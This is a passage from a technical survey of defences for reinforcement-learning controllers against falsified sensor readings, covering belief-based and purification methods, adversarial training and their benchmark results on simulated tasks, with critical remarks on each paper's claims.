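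The strength of the simulated attacker during training also matters. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too weak add little robustness, while attacks that are too strong can make the task effectively unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from. A designer who chooses a large ε to be safe may end up with a controller that never learns the task.

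### Particles as a set

Intersecting sets exactly is impractical when the state has many continuous components. For such problems, Sun and Zheng's method BP-DQN uses PF-RNN, the recurrent network with weighted particles. It keeps 30 particles and converts each into a predicted state, and these predictions form M. The minimum over M ignores the particles' weights, so a prediction with weight 0.001 can rule out an action as easily as one with weight 0.5.

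This approximation loses the guarantee that M contains the true state. PF-RNN learns from only 30 recorded episodes, in which both the controller and the attacker act at random. A network trained on random errors may learn to average readings, which would not help against a constant error. The training algorithm discards predictions more than ε from the reading, but the deployment algorithm that Sun and Zheng list does not. It computes each step's particles from the readings and actions up to the previous step, so a false reading first affects the controller's choice one step later.

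They tested BP-DQN in Gridworld, a walled map of 10 by 10 units, where the agent moves 0.5 units at a time. Reaching the gold earns 200 points, reaching a bomb loses 50, and every step loses 1. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that finds neither scores −100. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can shift the reported position by up to one move. The table gives means and standard deviations over 10 episodes.

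| Controller | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.5 | MinBest, ε = 0.5 | PA-AD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 156.5 ± 90.2 | −53 ± 86 | 98.2 ± 137 | −35.9 ± 118 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 ± 140 | −100 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 | −67.8 ± 78.3 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 |
| BP-DQN | 163 ± 26 | 176 ± 16 | 114 ± 114 | 177.2 ± 10.6 |

BP-DQN's advantage over plain DQN under PGD and PA-AD is far too large to be chance. Under MinBest, the difference of about 16 points is small compared with the variation between episodes. The comparison with SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN is less informative because neither had learned the task well. Both did badly even without an attack, so their low scores under attack don't show how a properly trained policy of that kind would perform.

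BP-DQN also scored slightly higher under PGD and PA-AD than with no attack. Either the defence completely removes the effect of these attacks, or the attacks are designed against a controller that chooses actions differently. For instance, the PGD attacker in Sun and Zheng's training algorithm assumes that the controller picks the best action for the false state, and ignores the particles and the minimum over them.

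Sun and Zheng removed one part of the method at a time and attacked with PGD at ε = 0.5. The complete method scored 176 ± 16. With pessimism alone, the controller considered random states within ε of the reading and scored −71 ± 91. Nine episodes that ran out of time and one that quickly reached the gold would give almost exactly this mean and spread. With the belief alone, plain DQN acted on a single predicted state and scored 45.7 ± 134.

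The history evidently helps in this task, since pessimism over the whole ε-ball nearly paralyses the agent. But the gap might have been narrower if each reduced version had used a network trained for its own way of acting. The pessimism-only version used BP-DQN's network, which was trained with PF-RNN's predictions, and the belief-only version used a network trained without attacks.

### A bound too loose to help

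Sun and Zheng also limit how much reward pessimism can lose. They analyse a simpler algorithm that considers the whole ε-ball around each reading and ignores history. They compare its action values under attack with the best possible values without an attack, and prove that after enough updates the largest gap is at most

(1+γ)/(1−γ)² · Δ, where Δ = 2εγ(lᵣ + lₚ|S|R_max/(1−γ)).

Here |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. The constants lᵣ and lₚ limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities can change with the distance between states. The factor 2ε appears because the true state and the worst state considered can lie on opposite sides of the reading, each up to ε away, as in the example of the vehicle that braked 12 m early. If action values change by at most L per unit of distance, the controller can misjudge a value by up to 2εL. These errors accumulate over future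 steps, which produces the factor in front of Δ.

With γ = 0.99, that factor is 1.99/0.0001, or 19,900. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is again 100, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.005. Even if the transition term were zero, the bound would be informative only if the immediate reward changed by no more than about 0.0025 over a distance of ε.

The transition term is usually much larger. On a grid of 100 cells with exact movement, shifting the starting cell by one can change a transition probability from 1 to 0, so lₚ is 1 per cell. With ε equal to one cell, the bound is about 394 million. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as ε approaches zero, but the bound is too large to be useful to a designer for a realistic attack.

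The action values may not converge during training, because the controller's policy and the attacker's response change with every update. In an example with three states, Sun and Zheng start with two tables of action values that differ by at most 10. One update increases the largest difference to at least 11γ, or 10.89 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

### Purifying images

For image inputs, Sun and Zheng's DP-DQN replaces the particles with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. The model trains on unattacked game frames, so it learns what real frames look like. When a possibly falsified frame arrives, DP-DQN runs some of the model's noise-removal steps on it. These steps are partly random, so repeated runs give slightly different results. Four cleaned frames form the set M, and the controller takes the pessimistic action over them.

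It works because small changes to individual pixels usually produce a frame that the game could never show. Pong's white bar always has a brightness of 236 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attack with ε = 15/255 spreads the bar's pixels over values from 221 to 251, and the model can move them back to 236. The method doesn't use history, so M here contains plausible originals of one frame, not the states that earlier readings allow.

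Sun and Zheng tested a standard version, DP-DQN-O, and a faster one, DP-DQN-F, which needs fewer noise-removal steps. The scores below are again means and standard deviations over 10 episodes, and the attack is PA-AD with ε = 15/255.

| Controller | Pong, no attack | Pong, PA-AD | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 ± 0 | −21 ± 0 | 34 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 ± 0 | −20 ± 0 | 30 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
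| WocaR-DQN | 21 ± 0 | −21 ± 0 | 31.2 ± 0.4 | 21.6 ± 1 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 ± 0.3 | 19.3 ± 0.8 | 28.8 ± 1.1 | 28.8 ± 1.3 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 ± 0.4 | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 31.2 ± 1 | 28.9 ± 1.1 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. WocaR-DQN's score of 21.6 is less impressive than it looks, because under this attack its policy moved forward whatever the screen showed.

Almost all of the improvement in Pong comes from purification. A plain DQN that received one cleaned frame scored 18.8 ± 1.6 under the same attack, half a point below the complete method. Pessimism without purification scored −21 ± 0.

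Against weaker attacks, a policy trained to react less to its input can do better than DP-DQN. Radial-DQN, another defence of this kind, scored 33.4 ± 0.5 in Freeway under PA-AD with ε = 3/255, compared with 28.3 ± 1 for DP-DQN-O and 31.4 ± 0.8 for DP-DQN-F. Radial-DQN failed in Pong at ε = 15/255, scoring −19. Sun and Zheng suspect that no single fixed policy is best against every type of attack.

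Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as independent of the attack budget, since the same trained policy handled all three budgets in their tests. But they changed the purification settings between tests. DP-DQN-O used 10 noise-removal steps for the two smaller budgets and 30 for the largest, and DP-DQN-F used different settings for different attacks in Pong. A real defender would have to choose the settings before knowing the attack. Sun and Zheng found that extra steps don't reduce the score, so a defender could use many steps every time, but the controller would run more slowly.

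Speed is already a problem. In the reported tests, DP-DQN-O processed 6.6 Pong frames per second, which would be too slow for the road vehicle's ten readings per second. DP-DQN-F processed 93 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. In Gridworld, BP-DQN ran at 192 steps per second and SA-DQN at 607.

### Wrong budgets and unclean training

The exact set is only as reliable as the assumed ε. In the grid example, the controller assumes shifts of at most one column. If the first reading correctly gives (2, 2) and the agent then moves to (3, 2), the attacker can break that assumption by reporting (5, 2), a shift of two columns. The controller expected columns 1–4, and the reading allows only columns 4–6, so it concludes that the agent is in column 4. The set no longer contains the true position, and the controller has no indication of the error.

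If the agent now moves to (4, 2) and the attacker reports (2, 2), the predicted states are in column 4 or 5 but the reading allows only columns 1–3, so the set of possible states is empty. An empty set proves that something in the model is wrong, so a designer could use it as an alarm. But the pessimistic rule then has no states to compare, and Sun and Zheng's update doesn't specify what the controller should do. Restarting from the latest reading would let the attacker choose the new set.

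*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from a finished policy and calculates how far the observation model can deviate before the policy's value falls by more than a chosen amount. One version of the calculation lets the deviation depend on the history, which suits an attacker with a memory. It gives a more cautious answer than the version in which the deviation depends only on the state and action.

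BP-DQN and DP-DQN also need a clean environment for training. Sun and Zheng tried to relax this requirement by training the policy under a PGD attack, with only 30 clean episodes for the belief or diffusion model. They call the resulting loss small, which is fair for Freeway, where DP-DQN-F's score under the strongest PA-AD attack fell from 28.9 to 23.6. But in Gridworld, BP-DQN's score under PA-AD with ε = 0.5 fell from 177.2 ± 10.6 to 13.1 ± 140.

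### Attacks on the belief itself

Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that exploits or even manipulates the controller's belief. The exact set with a correct ε limits the harm such an attacker can do, because no reading can remove the true state. The attacker can still keep the set large and make it include states that call for extreme caution, as with the agent that waited forever. BP-DQN's learned particles lack this protection, so an attacker might lead all 30 predictions away from the true state.

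A set of possible states also leaves out patterns in the attacker's behaviour, such as always shifting readings to the right. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that a controller could get more reward by detecting and exploiting such patterns. It presents what it describes as the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither side can gain much by changing only its own) when policies can depend on the history.

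Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the same group as Sun and Zheng, later tested DP-DQN against a different kind of falsification in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that earlier defences had succeeded because the usual attacks, which limit the change to each pixel, barely alter what an image means. Their attack, SHIFT, has no such limit. It uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic frame with a different meaning, such as one with the Pong ball in another place. One version, SHIFT-O, keeps the false frame consistent with the true history, while another, SHIFT-I, keeps it consistent with the false frames the controller has already seen.

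Purification doesn't help much when the false frame already looks real. In Pong, DP-DQN scored −20.6 ± 0.5 under SHIFT-O and −21.0 ± 0.0 under SHIFT-I, over 10 runs. It still scored only −9.2 ± 4.5 when SHIFT-O falsified at most a quarter of the frames. In Freeway, it scored 21.8 ± 3.2 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 ± 2.5 under SHIFT-I. A controller that moves forward without looking at the screen earns about 21 points there, roughly twice DP-DQN's score under SHIFT-I.

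Sun, Liu and colleagues did not test BP-DQN, and the exact set would be hard to apply to these images. Moving the ball in Pong changes a few pixels by far more than 15/255. If ε were large enough to allow such a change, B(o) would include frames with the ball almost anywhere, so the readings would rule out almost none of its positions.

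## Can a belief account for what an attacker would choose?

Bayes' rule could rank the states in such a set if the controller knew Z, but under an observation attack Z is the attacker's rule for choosing readings, which the controller doesn't know. If the attacker can shift a distance by up to 6 m, a reading of 36 m may come from any true distance between 30 and 42 m. Which distance is most likely depends on what the attacker would show at each one. An attack component replaces the unknown rule with a distribution that the designer picks in advance. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, by Roman Belaire, Arunesh Sinha and Pradeep Varakantham, derives the guess from the policy instead. An attacker who wants to do harm should prefer false readings that change the policy's action a lot, so the belief should give more weight to states where the observed reading would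 have that effect.

### The value lost to a false reading

Let V(o) be the value the policy would earn if the reading o were the true state and nobody attacked. Let U(b) be the value the same policy earns under attack, where b gives the probability of each possible true state. Belaire and colleagues call the difference V(o) − U(b) the adversarial counterfactual error. It is counterfactual because V(o) describes a world in which the reading was true.

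Nobody can calculate U(b) without knowing T and the attacker's rule, so they work with a cumulative surrogate:

δ(o,b) = R(o,a) − R(b,a) + γ E[δ(o′,b′)].

Here a is the policy's action, R(b,a) is the average reward over the states in the belief, and o′ and b′ are the next reading and belief. The first two terms compare the reward for the state shown in the reading with this average. If continuing earns 0 at the displayed distance, but the belief gives a 10 per cent chance of a crash worth −100, this step adds 10 to the error.

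The surrogate is not the whole error. Adding δ to U(b) gives the discounted total of the rewards that the false readings seem to promise, and V(o) may differ from that total because false readings need not follow one another as real states do. Belaire and colleagues prove that

|V(o) − U(b) − δ(o,b)| ≤ γKΞ/(1−γ).

K is the largest value of any state. Ξ is an upper bound on the total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that don't overlap) between two predictions of the next reading. One prediction is computed from T, assuming o is the true state, and the other from the belief and the attacker's rule. Subtracting the two value equations leaves a mismatch of at most γKΞ at each step, and the discounted sum of these mismatches gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

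With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and K = 100, the bound is 9,900Ξ. V(o) and the promised total both lie between 0 and 100, so they can differ by at most 100, and the bound is informative only if Ξ is below about 1 per cent. If a vehicle moves exactly 2 m closer at each step, a reading of 36 m should be followed by one of 34 m. If the attacker always adds 6 m and the belief allows for that, both predictions give 34 m for the next reading and the surrogate is exact. If the attacker instead changes the offset so that the next reading is certain to be 33.9 m, the distributions no longer overlap, so Ξ is 1 and the bound rises to 9,900.

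A second bound in the appendix, γL(ξ+ε)/(1−γ), avoids this jump by measuring how far apart the distributions are. Here L is the fastest rate at which V changes with distance, and ξ is the largest distance between the next-state distributions of two states within ε of each other. With exact motion, ξ equals ε, so the bound is 198Lε. This is informative only if values, on a scale of 100, change by less than about 0.5 over a distance of ε, and the vehicle's value changes by far more than that near the last safe braking point.

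Belaire and colleagues treat the remainder as something the controller cannot influence, and minimise δ alone.

### How the error enters training

PPO, the standard algorithm they modify, estimates the advantage of each action it tried, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then gradually makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The modified version, δ-PPO, reduces each advantage by λ times the error accumulated from that action onwards. With their λ of 0.2, an action with an advantage of 5 and an accumulated error of 30 gets 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1, so training makes it less likely.

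On the road, a policy trained only for reward might learn to stop 1 m before the obstacle. With a budget of 6 m, the states near that reading include some in which the vehicle has already hit the obstacle. The error in those states is large, so training favours stopping further back. This method needs no simulated attacker, and Belaire and colleagues present it as a defence that doesn't depend on training against a particular one.

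More caution can lower the score even under attack. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the score without an attack from 5,538 to 4,286, and the score under MAD from 4,986 to 4,021.

The calculation also needs the reward in nearby states that the controller never visited. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes this as a drawback of the method, which needs one additional network to estimate the error and another to predict those rewards.

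The belief shapes the policy's training, but the running controller receives only the current reading and doesn't compute a belief. A version for deep Q-networks works in much the same way. It chooses the action with the highest Q(o,a) − λδ(o,a), where Q and δ are trained networks.

### Two guesses at the attacker's choice

Both belief formulas measure how much a false reading changes the policy's action. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the relative entropy used earlier to measure errors in beliefs, to compare action probabilities: D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). Here π(s) denotes the action probabilities in state s, and B(o) is the set of states within ε of the reading o.

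The adversary-aware belief, A2B, is

b(s) = exp(D(π(s)‖π(o))) / Σₓ exp(D(π(x)‖π(o))), with the sum over all x in B(o).

It gives more weight to states where the policy would have acted very differently. The adversary-attack-aware belief, A3B, also asks whether the attacker had a better option. It gives each state a score

h(s) = D(π(o)‖π(s)) / D(π(ν̂(s))‖π(s)),

where ν̂(s) is the false reading that a 50-step PGD attack finds for state s. The belief is then

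b(s) = exp(h(s)) / Σₓ exp(h(x)).

This last operation, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, is called a softmax.

Suppose only two states could have produced the reading. The divergences below are invented and, for simplicity, the same in both directions.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence caused by showing o | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Divergence caused by the best attack | 2 | 10 |
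| Score h | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Weight under A3B | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Weight under A2B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A2B favours state 2 because the reading changes the action more there. A3B favours state 1 because an attacker in state 2 could have changed the action four times as much by showing a different reading.

The A3B weights can't differ by much. Since o is an allowed false reading for every state in B(o), o's divergence can't exceed that of the best attack. If PGD finds the best attack, every score lies between 0 and 1, and no state can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. Belaire and colleagues sample ten states from B(o) in their main tests, so each would have a weight between 3.9 and 23 per cent, which keeps A3B fairly close to a plain average.

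This flatness offers some protection. With the earlier crash penalty of 100, even a weight of 3.9 per cent on a crash state justifies braking. The sampling is a weaker point, because if the dangerous states fill 5 per cent of B(o), ten random samples miss all of them 60 per cent of the time. On HalfCheetah, two samples worked about as well as ten (4,981 and 4,986 under MAD), but that task has no rare, heavily penalised state comparable to a crash. Belaire and colleagues attribute the result to the softmax giving more weight to extreme values. For A3B, which can't produce extreme weights, a nearly flat average of slowly changing rewards seems a better explanation.

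Neither formula has an equivalent of ρ, the probability that a reading is false. If the attacker leaves a reading unchanged, the true state is o itself, which has zero divergence and so always gets the lowest weight. The ordinary advantage in δ-PPO compensates for this because it is computed as if each reading were true.

### A belief without a past

Unlike a Bayesian filter, A2B and A3B ignore both the previous belief and T. They build a new belief from each reading, so ten identical readings leave the same belief as one. The earlier example's jump in displayed distance from 38 to 42 m, while the vehicle was approaching the obstacle, would not affect the belief. The method is closer to a single Bayesian correction that starts from equal probabilities and uses exp(h(s)) as the likelihood.

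An extension in the appendix covers two readings. It weights each pair of previous and present states, using a policy that receives both readings, and then sums over the previous states. Ten candidates for each reading give 100 pairs, and every further reading multiplies that number by ten. Belaire and colleagues suggest keeping only the previous states with the most weight.

This version also omits T, so a pair can receive a high weight even if the vehicle couldn't have moved from one state to the other. This may be why the second reading helped so little. With an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, the HalfCheetah score rose from 5,110 to 5,171 under PGD and from 4,986 to 5,002 under MAD. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it rose from 3,370 to 3,411 under MAD and fell from 3,465 to 3,453 under PGD. These changes are smaller than the spreads the paper reports.

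### Regret, the earlier version

The approach grew out of a defence called RAD. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the value of a policy without an attacker minus its value with one. Minimising the largest regret over all possible attackers is impractical because there may be infinitely many, so RAD adds up a simpler quantity at each step:

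R(o,a) − min R(s,a), with the minimum over all s in B(o).

RAD therefore uses the lowest reward among nearby states, whereas A3B, the later method, uses a weighted average. RAD also needs no belief. Suppose continuing earns a reward of 1 in the state the sensor reports and in nine of ten nearby states, but −50 in the tenth. RAD computes an error of 51, while A3B computes one between 2 and 12, depending on how attractive the reading would have been to an attacker in the tenth state.

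One variant, RAD-CHT, models the attacker as well as the controller. Its lowest level has a random controller and a random attacker. At each higher level, a controller learns to minimise regret against a mixture of the attackers from lower levels, and a new attacker learns to defeat the lower-level controllers. The results were mixed. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, RAD-CHT scored higher than the simpler RAD-PPO under the MAD attack (4,228 to 3,922) but lower under PGD (4,009 to 4,136). On HalfCheetah, it scored slightly lower under both attacks. In a simulated road intersection without an attack, it scored 4.5, while RAD-PPO scored 9.9.

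### Results on simulated robots

For the main tests of A2B and A3B, Belaire and colleagues trained five policies per method from different random seeds and ran each policy for 50 episodes. The PGD attack used 10 steps and a stated budget of 0.1. They also trained a PA-AD attacker against each finished policy for 500 episodes. RADIAL in the table is the PPO version of the defence that Sun and Zheng tested as Radial-DQN.

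| Task and attack | Plain PPO | RADIAL | RAD | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 4,128 | 3,737 | 3,473 | 3,710 | 3,766 |
| Hopper, PGD | 128 | 3,070 | 3,110 | 3,299 | 3,465 |
| Hopper, PA-AD | 167 | 2,288 | 2,403 | 2,441 | 2,580 |
| HalfCheetah, none | 5,794 | 4,724 | 4,426 | 5,192 | 5,538 |
| HalfCheetah, PGD | −27 | 3,911 | 4,022 | 4,722 | 5,110 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-AD | −388 | 3,441 | 4,233 | 4,393 | 4,478 |
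| Walker2d, PA-AD | 427 | 3,703 | 3,864 | 3,997 | 4,931 |
| Ant, PA-AD | −121 | 2,567 | 2,756 | 2,821 | 3,205 |

A3B scored far higher than plain PPO under attack, but 9 per cent lower on Hopper and 4 per cent lower on HalfCheetah when undisturbed. The comparison with RAD is a better guide to what the belief adds. Under PA-AD, A2B scored only 2 to 4 per cent higher than RAD, while A3B scored 6 to 28 per cent higher. Belaire and colleagues say that KL divergence worked better than alternatives such as the distance between states or the minimum reward. They report no test with equal weights, which would have shown how much of A3B's gain comes from modelling the attacker and how much from averaging over neighbours.

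The PGD comparison is flawed because the reported attack budgets don't match. The RAD paper and the later one report identical scores for RADIAL and RAD under PGD on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the RAD paper gives the budget as 5/255, or about 0.02, and the later one gives 0.1. Either a stated budget is wrong or the methods faced attacks of different strengths.

Belaire and colleagues also raised the MAD budget on HalfCheetah. A3B scored 4,986 at a budget of 0.15 and 4,907 at 0.2, although its training covered only states within 0.1. At 0.3 its score fell to 3,896, with a standard deviation of 1,477, which suggests that some runs scored far lower.

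### The comparison with Protected

The strongest competitor was Protected, a method that trains several policies and, once deployed, shifts towards the ones that score well against the current attacker. Belaire and colleagues say that under PGD and MAD their approaches beat it "in all the cases, except Ant", with or without this adaptation, but their scores don't quite match that claim. With adaptation, Protected also leads on Walker2d under MAD, with 5,148 to A3B's 5,025. On Ant, A3B leads under PGD and trails only under MAD.

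Against PA-AD the claim would fail more clearly:

| Task under PA-AD | A3B | Protected, no adaptation | Protected, 10 rounds | Protected, full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,478 | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 |
| Walker2d | 4,931 | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 |
| Hopper | 2,580 | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 |
| Ant | 3,205 | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 |

Without adaptation, A3B is ahead of Protected on all four tasks. After ten rounds of adaptation, each a complete episode against the attacker, Protected is ahead on all four, though the difference on HalfCheetah is negligible. Belaire and colleagues regard adaptation as unrealistic for a self-driving car, because the car would have to finish whole journeys under attack, and perhaps crash, before it improved. That objection is sound for a vehicle but weaker for a system that can fail a few times without serious harm, and Protected would be the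 better choice there based on these results.

### Attackers with other aims

A3B assumes that the attacker wants to change the action as much as possible. MAD does this, so the assumption favours A3B in tests against MAD. An attacker who wants a crash may choose differently. Suppose that in the true state a policy brakes gently with probability 0.94, brakes hard with probability 0.05 and continues with probability 0.01. One false reading swaps the probabilities of gentle and hard braking, which gives a divergence of 2.61 but does little harm. Another raises the probability of continuing to 0.20 and lowers that of gentle braking to 0.75. Its divergence is only 0.43, but it makes a crash far more likely. If the swap is the best attack PGD finds, the dangerous reading has a score of 0.16, and A3B gives the true state close to its minimum weight.

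The RAD paper also shows that an attack can do more harm while changing fewer actions. In one set of attacks on a simulated highway, the attacker changed RADIAL's action in 5 per cent of attempts and RAD-CHT's in 60 per cent, yet RADIAL scored 4.2 and RAD-CHT scored 20.1. Without an attack, all the methods scored about 22. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their belief depends on KL divergence being an accurate measure of an attack's strength.

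An attacker who knows the belief rule can exploit it more directly. In the two-state example, an attacker in state 2 could show o even though a stronger false reading exists, and A3B would put two-thirds of the weight on state 1. If the designer then changes ν̂ to account for this, the attacker can change again. The factor of 2.7 limits the damage, since every sampled state keeps more than a third of the weight it would have if all were weighted equally.

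In practice, the attacker faces a finished policy that computes no belief, and can search for whatever harms it. The PA-AD attackers did this, so they were adaptive, but Belaire and colleagues used the same training procedure against every method. That can be too lenient. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 settings against each of six defences, and the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another. Their full evaluation used 2,328 trained attackers per agent. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attacker reduced a WocaR policy from 5,666 points to −89, whereas Belaire and colleagues report 4,148 for WocaR under PA-AD. The implementations also differed, so the search for better attackers may explain only part of that gap.

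A3B has not been tested with such a search. Andam and colleagues left it out when testing their own competing defence because it "did not converge after 2 million training steps". Belaire and colleagues had trained it for 900 episodes, or at most 900,000 steps if each episode had the usual limit of 1,000. A different simulator version or implementation could explain the failure, but the published scores still lack independent confirmation.

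The alternative to assuming a rule for the attacker is to let the attacker learn one. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that preparing for the worst case over a long horizon requires training the attacker and the controller in turns, although each then depends on the other's progress.

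## Can a policy with memory learn to filter by training against attackers?

A Bayesian filter needs an observation model, which the designer has to guess when the sensors are under attack. A recurrent policy doesn't need one. It keeps a memory vector h and updates it after each action a and reading o by h′ = f(h, a, o), learning the function f in training. The Bayesian filter's belief update has the same form, since the new belief depends only on the old belief, the last action and the new reading, so a large enough network could reproduce it. If the policy trains against attackers, it learns f partly from their false readings.

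### What the memory needs to store

Training for reward encourages the network to store a distinction only if it affects which action it chooses. In the earlier road example, where the attacker starts adding 6 m to the sensor reading partway through the approach, the memory needs to store only whether the reading has jumped upwards.

A memory learned by training against attackers doesn't have to contain probabilities. If a crash carries a penalty of 100 and a needless stop a penalty of 1, a vehicle should brake whether the probability of a crash is 2 per cent or 90 per cent, so the network may store the same vector in both cases. An engineer then can't recover the probability or check whether it is calibrated, for example whether events given a 10 per cent probability happen 10 per cent of the time. The network also doesn't compute P(o|b,a), the probability of observation o given belief b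 and action a, which a filter can use to raise an alarm when an observation is improbable.

A recurrent policy also lacks a separate model that the designer can inspect and change. If attacks become more common, the designer of a filter can raise ρ, the assumed probability of a false reading. If crashes become more harmful, the designer can keep the filter and change only the action values. A recurrent policy would need retraining in both cases.

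The attackers in training take the place of Z. Suppose the vehicle always starts 100 m from the obstacle, and in half of the training episodes an attacker adds 6 m to every reading. A first reading of 106 m reveals the attack, and the network can learn to subtract 6 m from the readings in that episode. If an attacker later adds 3 m, the first reading is 103 m, which never occurred in training, so the network may not respond sensibly. A filter's designer could cover this case by adding 3 m to the model's list of possible offsets.

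### Training in turns

Zhang and colleagues call their method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It updates the policy on a batch of experience while the attacker is held fixed, then updates the attacker while the policy is held fixed. When the attacker is fixed, the policy's task is a POMDP. Exact POMDP solvers can't handle simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network, an LSTM with 64 memory units.

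They compared policies with and without memory on four simulated robots. Each figure below is the lowest average score under six kinds of attack. "Penalty" means the training penalty on shifts in action probabilities.

| Task | PPO | PPO, LSTM | PPO, penalty | ATLA | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
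| Ant | −872 | −513 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, and on HalfCheetah the score was lower with it. This is to be expected, because training without false readings does not reward a network for checking for them. With ATLA, the LSTM scored higher than the memoryless network on all four tasks, although the difference on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes.

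On Ant, whose readings have 111 components, ATLA with memory did much worse than the penalty alone. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. A network may overreact to tiny changes in its input, and a policy may be a poor choice under false readings even if its network is perfectly smooth. The penalty addresses the first and ATLA the second, which would explain why combining them worked best on every task.

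These scores don't show that the LSTM computes anything like a belief. It might only smooth its inputs, or act more cautiously after erratic readings. Zhang and colleagues measured rewards and did not test what the memory contained.

Training took a lot of computation. Plain PPO trained for 2 million steps and ATLA for 5 million on every task except Ant, where both trained for 10 million. Results varied so much that Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness. They then trained 100 to 200 attackers against each selected policy. On Hopper, the full method's score under one strong attack fell from 3,181 after 80 per cent of its training to 2,244 at the end.

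### An attacker derived from the controller's values

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker. The attacker's reward is the controller's with the sign reversed, so the attacker's values are the controller's values under attack, also with the sign reversed. They call this symmetry between the two calculations symmetric policy evaluation. If the controller has learned Q(s,a), the program can estimate the result of showing a false reading ŝ in state s. It averages Q(s,a) over the actions that the policy would take on seeing ŝ. Call this average V(s,ŝ), leaving out a small term that rewards random actions. The simulated attacker then follows

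ν(ŝ|s) ∝ p(ŝ|s) exp(−V(s,ŝ)/α),

where p spreads probability evenly over the allowed readings and α controls how strongly the attacker prefers harmful ones. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and one false reading would make the policy continue (worth −5) while another would make it brake (worth 0). With α = 1, the attacker shows the first reading 99.3 per cent of the time. With α = 5, it does so 73 per cent of the time.

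This formula gives the probability of each reading in each true state, so a Bayesian filter could use it as Z. Nakanishi and colleagues use it only for training, and their policy reacts only to the current reading. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate the formula, and the other, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst reading it can find with random ones.

The method works with SAC, an algorithm that can reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. It needed 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the task. Nakanishi and colleagues report that ATLA needed 20 million steps for Ant and 10 million for the other tasks. These figures are twice those that Zhang and colleagues give, probably because Nakanishi and colleagues also count the attacker's steps. Each score below is again the lowest under any attack.

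| Task | ATLA | SAC | SAC, penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,806 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 2,359 | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 2,408 | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |

VALT-SOFT scored higher than ATLA on all four tasks, with at most about a seventh of the steps. The attacker formula explains only part of this advantage. On Hopper, plain SAC was already almost as robust, and on Walker2d the simple penalty did better. On Ant, PPO with the penalty scored 3,196, more than any method in the table. ATLA also did worse on Ant and HalfCheetah in these tests than in the original ones, despite the same attack budgets. Nakanishi and colleagues used more kinds of learned attacker, which may explain some of the drop, and separate training runs may also have produced weaker policies.

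### Detecting and repairing false readings

Memory can also be added in front of an existing policy. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two recurrent autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and then rebuild it. The first, the detector, learns to rebuild sequences of ordinary readings. If any component of the rebuilt reading differs from the one received by more than a threshold, the second network, the denoiser, supplies a replacement. Otherwise the policy receives the reading unchanged.

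Xiong and colleagues recorded ordinary runs, falsified the recorded readings with two kinds of attack, and trained the denoiser to restore the originals. The robot therefore never had to operate under attack, which could damage real equipment.

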